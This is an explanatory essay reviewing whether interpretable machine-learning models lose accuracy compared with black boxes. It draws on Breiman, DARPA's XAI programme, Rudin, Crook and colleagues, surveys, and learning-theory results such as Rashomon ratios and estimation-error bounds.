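# Does explainable AI cost performance, and does large-scale feature extraction remove the cost?

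## What the trade-off claim says and where it came from

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or answer for them. Much of the field starts from a supposed trade-off, in which systems that perform better are harder to understand. Suppose a hospital wants a tool to flag patients at risk of sudden deterioration. It could use a printed score card, on which a nurse adds up points for age, breathing rate and blood pressure, or a neural network, which combines several hundred measurements through millions of learned numbers. In a test on 1,000 past patients, the score card classifies 840 correctly and the network 870. If the trade-off is real, the hospital has to decide whether a readable tool is worth 30 more mistakes. Otherwise, somebody could build a score card as accurate as the network.

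### The terms

In machine learning, a *model* is the rule that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a probability of deterioration. A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps the details secret. Only complexity matters to the trade-off, since publishing a secret model would not change its predictions.

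An *interpretable model* is one whose own workings a person can follow. Rudin doubts that a single definition could serve every field, but usually the designer has constrained the model's form, for instance by allowing only a few variables. Models of the same type can differ in interpretability. A decision tree with six questions is readable, but Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that trees may stop being explainable if they grow arbitrarily large.

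A *post-hoc explanation* describes a finished model's behaviour without changing the model. For the hospital's network, it might be a list of the measurements that most raised one patient's predicted risk. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes the model's computation. A doctor may find an explanation clear and plausible even if it is not faithful at all.

*Performance* means how well a system does its task on data it has not met before, and researchers measure it in several ways. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. It misleads when the outcome is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, for example, a tool that never raises the alarm is 95% accurate. The AUC ("area under the curve") avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who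 did not, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, while a coin toss and the tool that never raises the alarm both score 0.5.

Prediction loss takes account of how confident the model was. The most common form is log loss, in which the penalty for each case is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what then happened. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. Developers of language models use the same measure, with the next word of a text in place of the patient's outcome. Different measures can give different results. For example, halving every predicted risk changes the loss but not the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. The claim that interpretability "costs performance" is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

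### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians discussed a conflict between accuracy and interpretability well before the recent growth of AI; *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) cites work on it from 1999. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) was an influential early statement by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant. He divided his profession into two cultures. Data modellers, whom he put at 98% of statisticians, assume that some formula, such as a linear regression, generated the data, and then estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers. He argued that a simple formula is easy to understand, but that conclusions drawn from it are about the formula and may be wrong if it is a poor model of nature.

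Breiman's main example of the conflict compares two related methods. A decision tree puts each case through a series of questions to reach a prediction, and anyone can read the questions. Breiman grew a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts. When he presented it to the state's judges, one branch singled out a district with long delays, and he later overheard one judge tell another that this confirmed an old suspicion. A random forest grows many trees, say 100, with a random element in the choice of each question, and combines their predictions by vote. Nobody can easily work out why 100 trees together produced a given prediction. Breiman graded single trees A+ on interpretability and B on prediction, and forests F on interpretability and A+ on prediction.

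Breiman based his grades for prediction on a comparison of single trees and forests on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The gap varied widely. In a letter-recognition task, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and the forest 3.4%; on breast cancer data, the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%; on diabetes data, they were 25.3% and 24.2%. The difference on the diabetes data is about one patient in a hundred, and few hospitals would give up a readable tool for that. But the grades for interpretability were Breiman's own judgement. His single trees also all came from CART, a program from 1984, so the comparison gives the loss from using CART, which may be larger than the loss from using the best model a person could read.

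Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the old preference for simpler explanations. But he saw no dilemma from a goal-oriented point of view, and advised statisticians to go for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

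The same paper describes an effect that critics of the trade-off later used in their own arguments. Breiman noticed that many different models often have almost the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Many of these equations may come within 1% of the lowest error, yet each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Researchers now call the models within a small margin of the best the *Rashomon set*. Breiman used the effect against the data modellers. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, he argued that if many models are equally good, nobody can determine which one generated the data. But a large set of nearly equal models may also include one that is easy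 to read.

### The DARPA chart

Fifteen years after Breiman's paper, a picture of the claim appeared, which Fazelpour describes as widely shared. On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), opens with a short history. Early AI systems reasoned by logical rules and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Later systems learned their own internal representations from data, and became more effective but harder to explain. DARPA concluded that there was an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and added that the highest-performing methods were often the least explainable.

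The chart came a day later, in slides the programme's manager used to brief prospective applicants. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) plotted prediction accuracy against explainability and placed the common families of models along a falling curve. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees were at the explainable but less accurate end. Random forests, several kinds of statistical model and others were in between.

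The curve was not based on data. The slides give no dataset, no task and no units for either axis, and they mark explainability as "notional". Gunning (2017) kept that label in a programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI*, and two years later Gunning and Aha called the whole figure a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin later objected to the chart partly because it lacked data. Even with data, it would be hard to give each model family a single position on such a chart, because a family contains both small, readable models and huge ones, and the gap between two methods changes from task to task, as it did in Breiman's ten comparisons.

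DARPA also did not present the curve as a permanent limit. Gunning headed the list of methods "Learning Techniques (today)" and put beside it a "new approach" meant to produce more explainable models while keeping performance high. DARPA was offering to pay research teams to develop methods that did better than the curve, which makes sense only if the curve describes the techniques of 2016 and not every possible technique. Gunning and Aha later wrote, a little more cautiously, that there "seems to be" an inherent tension.

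### A precise version of the claim

A tension that is "inherent" but holds only "often" is hard to test, so Crook and colleagues restated the claim in a form that can be debated. They say that for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa.

Because the claim covers only "some" tasks, a single counterexample does not refute it. If a short list of rules predicts re-arrest as well as any network does, the trade-off may still hold for recognising faces. "Real-world" excludes artificial datasets built to force the result. "Necessarily" is the hardest part to prove, because failing to find a good interpretable model, even after a long search, does not prove that none exists. A badly built network can be made both more accurate and more interpretable, so a charitable reading has to limit the claim to models at the frontier, where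 any gain in accuracy or interpretability means a loss in the other.

Crook and colleagues introduce this frontier in a second version, which adds development time and, for simplicity, holds expertise and money constant. With a fixed amount of time, developers must choose between performance and explainability, but with more time they may find a model that is better on both. In this version, a hospital that needs its tool in a month faces a harsher trade-off than one that can wait three years, even if the patients are the same.

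The weaker claim is only that performance and explainability often move in opposite directions. Crook and colleagues accept this as a general pattern, with examples from computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and game playing. They suggest that it arises partly because large models are harder to understand than small ones, and partly because neural networks spread information over many units, whereas a decision tree consists of distinct questions. They add that a network's inputs can interact in non-linear ways, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of any one input. Even if all of this is true, a readable model could still exist that would have done just as well for a given hospital. Breiman's error rates therefore support the weaker claim but cannot establish the stronger one.

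The plausibility of the stronger claim also depends on what counts as making a model more explainable. If a good post-hoc explanation counts, the hospital can improve explainability without changing its model's predictions, and the claim looks false. If only interpretable models count, the claim looks much more plausible.

### Three routes to an explanation

The hospital can restrict itself to models that its staff can read. Fazelpour describes this choice in terms of sets. Let *H* be all the models that the developers could choose from, *C* the interpretable ones among them, and *L*(*h*) the loss of a model *h*. Because *C* is a part of *H*,

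min *L*(*h*) over *C* ≥ min *L*(*h*) over *H*.

The difference between the two sides is the *interpretability cost*. It is zero if the best model in *H* is interpretable. Fazelpour also allows a small margin, so a trade-off arises only when the Rashomon set, the set of models within that margin of the best, contains no interpretable model. The inequality holds for whatever data the loss refers to, but developers choose their models using past cases. The restricted model can perform better on new patients, because a more flexible one may have fitted chance patterns in the old records.

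DARPA's "interpretable models" strategy follows this route, and its "deep explanation" strategy mostly does too. In deep explanation, developers alter a neural network or its training so that it learns more explainable features. The altered network is a different model and may predict worse than the original.

The second route leaves the network unchanged and adds a post-hoc explanation. The predictions stay the same, so performance on the task cannot fall. Fazelpour notes that many such methods work with any model and that in those cases there is no trade-off to worry about, though doubts about the reliability of the explanations remain. Rudin describes two ways the explanations can go wrong. One is that they can disagree with the network. If a second model serves as the explanation and matches the network's output 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know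 which cases those are.

An explanation can also misdescribe how a model works even when their outputs match. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has used, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model doesn't use race. A judge who read it would wrongly believe that the model does. Some post-hoc methods deserve more suspicion than others. Crook and colleagues cite a test of methods that highlight the influential parts of an image, which checks whether the highlights respond to features relevant to the class. Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed.

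On the third route, the hospital builds a simplified version of the network and uses it in the network's place. It can start with what DARPA called "model induction", in which developers feed inputs to a finished black box, observe its outputs and infer an approximate model that people can understand. As long as the network still makes the predictions, the approximation only serves to explain them. If the approximation replaces the network, the explanation becomes faithful by construction because staff are reading the rules that produce the warnings, but the mismatch between the two models then affects the predictions instead of the explanation.

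The network in the earlier example was right about 870 of 1,000 patients. A substitute that agrees with it on 900 of them gives the opposite answer on the other 100. The substitute could therefore be right about as few as 770 patients, if the network was right about all 100, or as many as 970, if the network was wrong about all 100. Agreement with the network is a poor guide to performance, so the hospital would have to test the substitute on patients whose outcomes it knows.

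Researchers can use some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, for either the second or the third route. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a sum of more readable features. Researchers can study these features without changing the model's output, but if the model has to run on the rewritten numbers, its predictions lose any information the features fail to capture.

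## What surveys of explainable AI claim, and the dispute over it

Crook and colleagues write that researchers often take the trade-off for granted, and they give three examples. One is an article by Gunning, the manager of DARPA's programme, and five co-authors. The other two are surveys, which collect and sort a field's published work. Survey authors can only pass on evidence that somebody has gathered, so it matters what they cite, even though their wide reading makes their claims look well supported.

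### Where the surveys got the claim

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) covered about 400 works in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Their introduction asserts a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency, citing a 2018 survey by Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić, the other survey on Crook and colleagues' list. Later they repeat the claim and cite a third survey, by Gilpin and colleagues, but this time they describe a conflict between how simple an account of a system's workings is and how complete it is. That conflict affects explanations of the model without changing its predictions. The hospital's network would classify just as many patients correctly whether the nurses were given a one-line summary of it or a fifty-page one.

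Their main discussion of the trade-off is more careful. They warn of myths about the subject and agree with Rudin that complex models are not always more accurate. They expect no benefit from complexity if the data are well structured and the variables are good, as in some factories, where the measurements come from a tightly controlled physical process. They say the trade-off appears only if the true relationship between inputs and outcome is complex, the data cover a wide range of each variable's possible values, and there is enough data to train a complex model. Otherwise, they write, added complexity only makes the task harder.

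Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite no test of these conditions, such as a comparison of models on datasets that meet them and datasets that do not. Instead, they offer a chart that they call a "tentative representation" and that they based on Gunning's 2017 programme update. To the trade-off they added an area of possible improvement, where they hope explanation methods will help. Gunning had labelled his version "notional", but other researchers now cite the survey for the trade-off. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also concede that the field has no agreed measure of explainability, without which nobody can put numbers on one of the chart's two axes. They endorse guidelines under which developers should consider interpretable models before black boxes.

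*Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) is a survey of surveys. It covers 58 papers, found by searching eight databases for reviews that discuss open problems in explainable AI and adding a few papers from the reference lists. Its short section on the trade-off gives no measurements. It repeats Rudin's exception for structured data and the three conditions from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, so the appearance of those conditions in both surveys doesn't mean that two teams reached them independently. Saeed and Omlin also raise the question of who should settle the trade-off, and suggest that developers discuss it with the system's users so that they know the risks of misclassification and opacity.

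*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with a short review, does cite measurements, which come from two studies. One, by Johansson and colleagues (2011), compared methods on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests were the best black boxes, and an algorithm called Chipper was the best interpretable method. On average the forests were ahead by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. Garouani and colleagues call this a limited penalty, but a hospital might not, since a 5% gap would mean 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. An AUC gap of 0.1 is a fifth of the range between random guessing (0.5) and a perfect model (1.0).

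The other study, by Bell and colleagues in 2022, found no direct trade-off in public-policy tasks. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies judged interpretability differently. Johansson and colleagues classified models as interpretable or opaque by type. Bell and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output and identify its key variables, and found that the type of model was a poor guide to how well people did.

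Garouani and colleagues also ran their own experiments, building logical rules into a small neural network. With correct rules, the network's accuracy rose from 85.52% to 85.85% at predicting income from census records, and from 94.37% to 94.65% at classifying DNA sequences, gains of about three cases in 1,000. To see what the finished network relied on, the researchers had to use SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Neither experiment included an interpretable model for comparison, so they test whether rules help a network but don't measure how interpretability affects performance.

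In the three works, the authors support the claim of a trade-off with another survey in four passages, DARPA's chart in one, and a measured performance gap in one.

### Old methods against new ones

Rudin wrote that every recent review she knew of implied that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability generally occurs. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, which allows for one in particular cases. She also objects to judging interpretable models by old methods, such as by comparing CART, a program from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

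The age of the method matters because older programs such as CART build a tree one question at a time, taking whichever question looks best at that moment, and afterwards prune the branches that do not help. The question that looks best at first may not lead to the best tree. According to Rudin, such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. If the tree does badly, nobody can tell whether readable models are bad at the task or the program missed a good one.

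Newer methods search for the best small model directly. Among all models *f* of a chosen type, they look for the one that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* misclassifies) + λ × size(*f*),

where the size might be the number of rules, and λ is the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one error per 100 training cases to earn its place. The search is hard. Checking every possible list of rules could take a laptop longer than the universe will last, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, uses mathematical proofs to discard most of the candidates unseen. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than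 three. Everybody else gets a prediction of no arrest.

Rudin reports that these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. This is weak evidence against the trade-off, because COMPAS is a black box only in being secret. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and people could probably read it if the owner published it. Matching it therefore does not show that a readable model can match a complex one. Two more relevant studies that she cites, one of them her own, found interpretable and standard machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting re-arrest.

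Crook and colleagues do not directly answer the point about old methods. They object instead to an imbalance in effort. Rudin expects the builders of an interpretable model to spend a lot of time and expertise on it, but she does not ask how well a team could explain a black box with the same resources, for example by systematically reverse-engineering it. Both complaints seem fair to me as stated, and they are compatible. A proper comparison would use current methods on both sides and give each side the same time and expertise.

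The same question of effort comes up again with the data.

### Meaningful variables

Rudin limits her main claim to structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure. After ordinary preparation of such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between simple models, such as a short list of rules, and complex ones, such as deep networks. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models they found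 were small ones with meaningful variables. Rudin argues that in such cases interpretability increases accuracy.

The project is good evidence that readable models help people repair their data. It is weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable, because a team could use a simple model to clean the data and then train a black box on it. Rudin's second example concerns the final model itself. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from the variables, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

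Crook and colleagues accept that refining variables by hand may be better for some tasks. They doubt that it works everywhere, because of what they call hidden patterns: complex combinations of inputs that help with prediction but are difficult to state simply. Rudin had argued that if a black box can find such a pattern, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers in image recognition and language processing spent decades designing variables by hand or deriving simple ones with general-purpose mathematical tools, and the results were inadequate. Deep networks, which learn their own variables during training, did much better.

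They also suggest why people could not write the variables down. Almost everyone can recognise a face, but nobody knows how to define one in terms of pixels, which is how a computer receives an image. Even if researchers could define some of the necessary variables, there may be too many to encode by hand. Large language models seem to support this. They learned to write coherent text as developers made them larger, and Crook and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that larger models can learn subtle dependencies between words.

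This history is strong evidence that interpretable methods performed much worse in those fields, but it compares old methods with new ones. Crook and colleagues mention that early researchers had little computing power and small datasets, so some of the gap may come from better hardware and more data. Still, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the data are pixels and sound files. She maintains only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into networks for such tasks without losing accuracy. Her position holds for the hospital's table of ages and blood pressures, but whether interpretability reduces accuracy on its X-rays is still disputed.

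### Misleading explanations

If post-hoc explanations worked well, the hospital could keep its black box and lose little understanding. Rudin argues that they cannot be fully faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. She proposes calling most of them "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

She also argues that an explanation can leave out so much that it becomes useless. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which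 hides the problem.

Crook and colleagues reply that Rudin's criticism applies more to methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs than to methods that use its internal workings. Some methods of the second kind, such as Grad-CAM, pass checks of faithfulness, so Crook and colleagues want researchers to test each method separately. But passing these checks is a modest achievement, because a heatmap could highlight the relevant parts of an image and still leave the user unsure why the network chose "husky".

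They admit that saliency maps are incomplete and might omit a weak influence that matters, such as a person's sex. To find such influences, they point to TCAV, a method that lets a user choose a concept, such as "striped" or "female", and measure its influence on a network's classifications. They add that an incomplete explanation is sometimes enough, because it can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. One of Rudin's own cases supports this. A network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the mistake.

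### What a count of papers can measure

In Saeed and Omlin's table of open problems, 23 of the 58 papers call for more formal definitions and measures, while five, two of which are not surveys, raise the trade-off between explainability and performance. Even as a record of what researchers consider important, the count of five may be misleading, because an author who takes the trade-off for granted may see no reason to list it as a problem.

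To measure how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model, researchers have to run interpretable and uninterpretable models on the same data and compare their errors, which counting papers cannot replace. Pooling published comparisons would help only if they were a fair sample, and Rudin gives reasons to doubt that they are. Reviewers often reject papers that report small differences between algorithms, so authors have an incentive to choose favourable datasets and put less work into tuning the methods they compare against, which exaggerates the differences. But anyone promoting a new method has this incentive, including inventors of interpretable ones, so the bias could favour either kind of model. Rudin also thinks that belief in the trade-off discourages researchers from trying to build interpretable models, in which case the literature would contain few good ones even if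 they were possible.

The size of the accuracy loss can determine whether there is a dilemma. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, define a trade-off as a case where no option satisfies both aims and the choice is hard because each option is better in some relevant respect. They argue that once developers specify where and for what purpose they will use a model, either some model satisfies both aims or one option is clearly preferable. A hospital may find the decision easy if choosing the score card would lose one correct classification in 1,000, but may find it harder if it would lose 30. Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would show the size of the loss in each case.

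## When theory predicts a loss of accuracy

A test on past patients can show that the hospital's score card makes 30 more mistakes than its network, but not why, or whether the gap would remain with ten times as many records. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well models trained on limited data perform on new cases, gives partial answers to both questions. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, applied it to the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which they said nobody had formally studied before. They concluded that requiring models to be interpretable can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the task and the amount of data.

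### Two sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues don't define interpretability. They assume only that, for a given task and audience, somebody can pick out the interpretable models, *C*, from the full set, *H*. The judgement could depend on the depth of a decision tree, or on whether a panel of people thinks an image classifier relies on sensible regions of a picture. Enforcing interpretability then means searching *C* instead of *H* for the model with the fewest mistakes on the training cases.

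The error of the chosen model on new cases has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the set, which would remain even with unlimited data. *Estimation error* is the extra error that comes from choosing a model using a limited sample, because the model that looks best on the training cases may not be the best one. Suppose the best possible score card would misclassify 14% of patients and the best possible network 10%. Trained on the hospital's records, the score card misclassifies 16% and the network 13%. The score card then has 4 points more approximation error and 1 point less estimation error, so the network is 3 points more accurate. With far fewer records, the error rates might be 17% for the score card and 20% for the network, which would make the score card more accurate.

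Restricting the search to *C* cannot lower the approximation error, as the earlier inequality shows, but it usually lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training cases by chance. If the hospital has far more records than the flexibility of *H* requires, estimation error is small for both sets, so the restriction reduces accuracy unless *C* contains a model about as good as the best in *H*. With fewer records, the restriction may lower estimation error by more than it raises approximation error, and the interpretable model is then more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that published reports of losses and of gains from interpretability can therefore both be right.

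They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the models in a set can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of three, because they can split three well-placed points into two groups in every possible way but cannot do this for any set of four points.

The analysis requires that the judgement of whether a model is interpretable does not depend on the training data. A team that trains several models and keeps whichever one looks readable breaks this condition, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case open. They also do not account for people disagreeing about whether a model is interpretable.

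### How the amount of data changes the comparison

For a set with a finite number of models, a short calculation shows how large the estimation error can be. Take one model, fixed in advance. The chance that its error rate on *n* training cases differs from its true error rate by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). For a set of |*H*| models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most |*H*| times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for *t* gives

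*t* = √( ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (2*n*) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's training error is then within *t* of its true error. The chosen model may look better than it is by *t*, and the best model may look worse than it is by *t*, so the true error of the chosen model is at most

best error in the set + 2*t*.

Now suppose there are 10⁴ readable rules, the best of which has an error of 0.12, and 10¹² complex rules, the best of which has an error of 0.10. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

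| Training cases | Bound for the readable rules | Bound for the complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.143 | 0.135 |

With 500 cases, the readable rules have the lower bound, even though their best rule is worse. The two bounds cross at about 20,000 cases, and by 50,000 the complex rules have the lower one. The bound depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so the complex set, which is 100 million times as large, needs only about 2.4 times as many cases to reach the same *t*.

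These figures are upper bounds, not predicted errors. With 500 cases, the learned readable rule could have an error between 0.12 and 0.35, and the learned complex rule between 0.10 and 0.45, so the complex rule may still be more accurate. The bound guarantees that the complex rule is more accurate only from about 157,000 cases, where 2*t falls below the 0.02 difference in error between the two best rules. It can never guarantee that the readable rule is more accurate, because the learner might pick the best complex rule by chance.

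These bounds are also a poor guide to how neural networks perform. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a learned model may do much better on new cases than in the worst case, and Crook and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that networks often do not overfit even when they have more parameters than training cases. The hospital therefore cannot assume that a score card will do better than a network just because the network has millions of parameters and there are few records.

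The readable rules can lose even their advantage in estimation error if a complex model can be nearly perfect. The usual bound on estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(*K*/*n*), where *K* is the flexibility of the set of models and *n* is the number of cases. If the best model in the set makes almost no mistakes, the bound can shrink much faster, in proportion to *K*/*n*. Ignoring constants, at 10,000 cases a complex set with *K* = 100 and a near-perfect best model would have a bound of 0.01, while a simple set with *K* = 10 and an imperfect best model would have a bound of about 0.03.

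### The cost of searching

Even if *C* contains a model as accurate as any in *H*, finding it may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook. Suppose the hospital wants a rule that flags a patient who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists, such as "over 70 and breathing fast", "low blood pressure and fever" or "recent surgery and no appetite". Suppose also that some rule of this form classifies every patient correctly. Computer scientists have proved that, if the complexity classes RP and NP differ, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in a time that grows only as a power of the number of variables. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP differ, but this is unproven.

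The task becomes feasible if the rule may take another form. Any three-list rule is equivalent to a longer list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "*u* or *v* or *w*", with one part taken from each of the three original lists. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 40³ = 64,000 possible triples, and an algorithm can treat each triple as a variable and quickly learn which ones must hold. But the result may be a list of thousands of triples that nobody can follow. Learning it may also take more training cases, because the known limit on the number needed grows with the cube of the number of variables rather than in proportion to it. In this example the readable rule is just as accurate and may need less data, but finding it may take too much computation.

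Crook and colleagues similarly point out that finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so a proof that a good small tree exists does not mean that anybody can find it in a reasonable time. Rudin reports that current programs find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Both claims can be true, because NP-hardness concerns how quickly search time grows in the worst case, and a tree that people can read has to be small anyway. For the hospital's table of measurements, search time is probably a minor obstacle.

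### The price of interpretability

Dziugaite and colleagues sort models into two groups, but the hospital may want to know how much accuracy it gains from each addition to its score card. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They give each model *m* a cost *c*(*m*), such as its mean squared error, and an interpretability loss *L*(*m*), which is higher for models that are harder to read. For every level ℓ, they look for

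min *c*(*m*) subject to *L*(*m*) ≤ ℓ.

Plotting the lowest cost against ℓ gives a curve. The *price of interpretability* is the accuracy a user gives up by moving along the curve to a more interpretable model.

They define *L* by assuming that people take in a model piece by piece and counting the steps needed to build it. In a linear formula, a step sets or changes one coefficient; in a decision tree, it adds one question. In one example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. The lowest mean squared error is 2.04 with no steps, 0.42 with one, and 0.25 with two. A user who wants only one variable accepts an error 0.17 higher than with both.

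The order of the steps can also matter. The best two-variable formula adds points for height and subtracts them for weight. Adding the height term first reduces the error from 2.04 to 1.13, but adding the weight term first raises it to 4.74, because heavier children are usually older. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose a second measure of *L*, a weighted sum of the errors after each step. Depending on how the steps are weighted, it favours either formulas with few steps or formulas in which every step makes sense by itself.

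They tried this measure on test scores from Californian schools. The starting formula used only the share of pupils who qualified for a cheaper lunch, and the method improved it in four steps:

| Step | Change to the formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting formula | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Correct the coefficient for cheaper lunches | 0.117 |
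| 3 | Add the share of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

The lowest possible error was 0.095, so a formula with four of the ten available variables achieved nearly all of the possible improvement. But Bertsimas and colleagues compared linear formulas only with each other, so the result shows only how much accuracy a short formula loses relative to a long one. A random forest might have done better than either. They also measured the error on the same data used to fit the formulas, which leaves out estimation error and so tends to make the longer formulas look better than they are. They did not test whether people find the shorter formulas easier to follow.

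### Does a good simple model exist?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, looked for a way to judge how likely *C* is to contain a model about as good as the best in *H* before searching for one. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in a set *F* that belong to the Rashomon set, which they define as the models whose training error is within a small margin of the lowest. If 1,000 out of 100,000 models are within the margin, the ratio is 1%.

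Their basic idea is that if many models are good, at least one is probably simple. If the simple models are a random sample of *F* and the ratio is *r*, the chance that *k* simple models include no good one is about (1 − *r*)^*k*. With a ratio of 1% and 526 simple models, this is about 0.5%. With a ratio of 0.1%, it takes roughly 5,000 simple models to make the chance that small. If the simple models do include a good one, the hospital could search only those models and come close to the best error in *F*, with only the small set's estimation error.

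Semenova and colleagues admit that the random sample is artificial. Simple models resemble each other, so they may all be bad at the same task. A more realistic theorem in the paper instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one with similar outputs, and that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its loss. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models.

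The existence of an accurate simple model follows largely from the assumptions. If every good complex model has a simple one close to it, then so does the best complex model, and the other assumption implies that this simple model's loss is nearly as low. The size of the Rashomon set mainly affects how many good simple models there are. Meeting the assumption of closeness can also require a very large model. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for approximating a smooth function by one that is constant on each of *N* regions, as the output of a decision tree is. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the error can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many regions, which would make the tree too large for a person to read. In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible set, and it is not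 necessarily interpretable.

Semenova and colleagues ran five common algorithms on 38 tabular classification datasets and estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of 5 percentage points. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms had training errors within about 5 points of each other, including the two simplest, logistic regression and CART. The researchers suggest using this pattern as a quick test, since a search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile if several standard algorithms do about equally well on a dataset. On all 52 datasets they examined, including 14 with numerical outcomes, the best model's error fell at first as they allowed more complex models and then levelled off.

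A margin of 5 points is generous, though. The hospital's score card is only 3 points behind the network, so it would count as equally good despite its 30 extra mistakes. The "large" ratios were also only about 10⁻³⁷%, and at that value the random-sample argument would require more than 10³⁹ simple models. The ratios are probably this small for a harmless reason. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and nearly all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign two labels to them are useless. But ratios this small mean that the support for the theory comes from the correlation between the ratio and the algorithms' results, which Semenova and colleagues call evidence, not proof.

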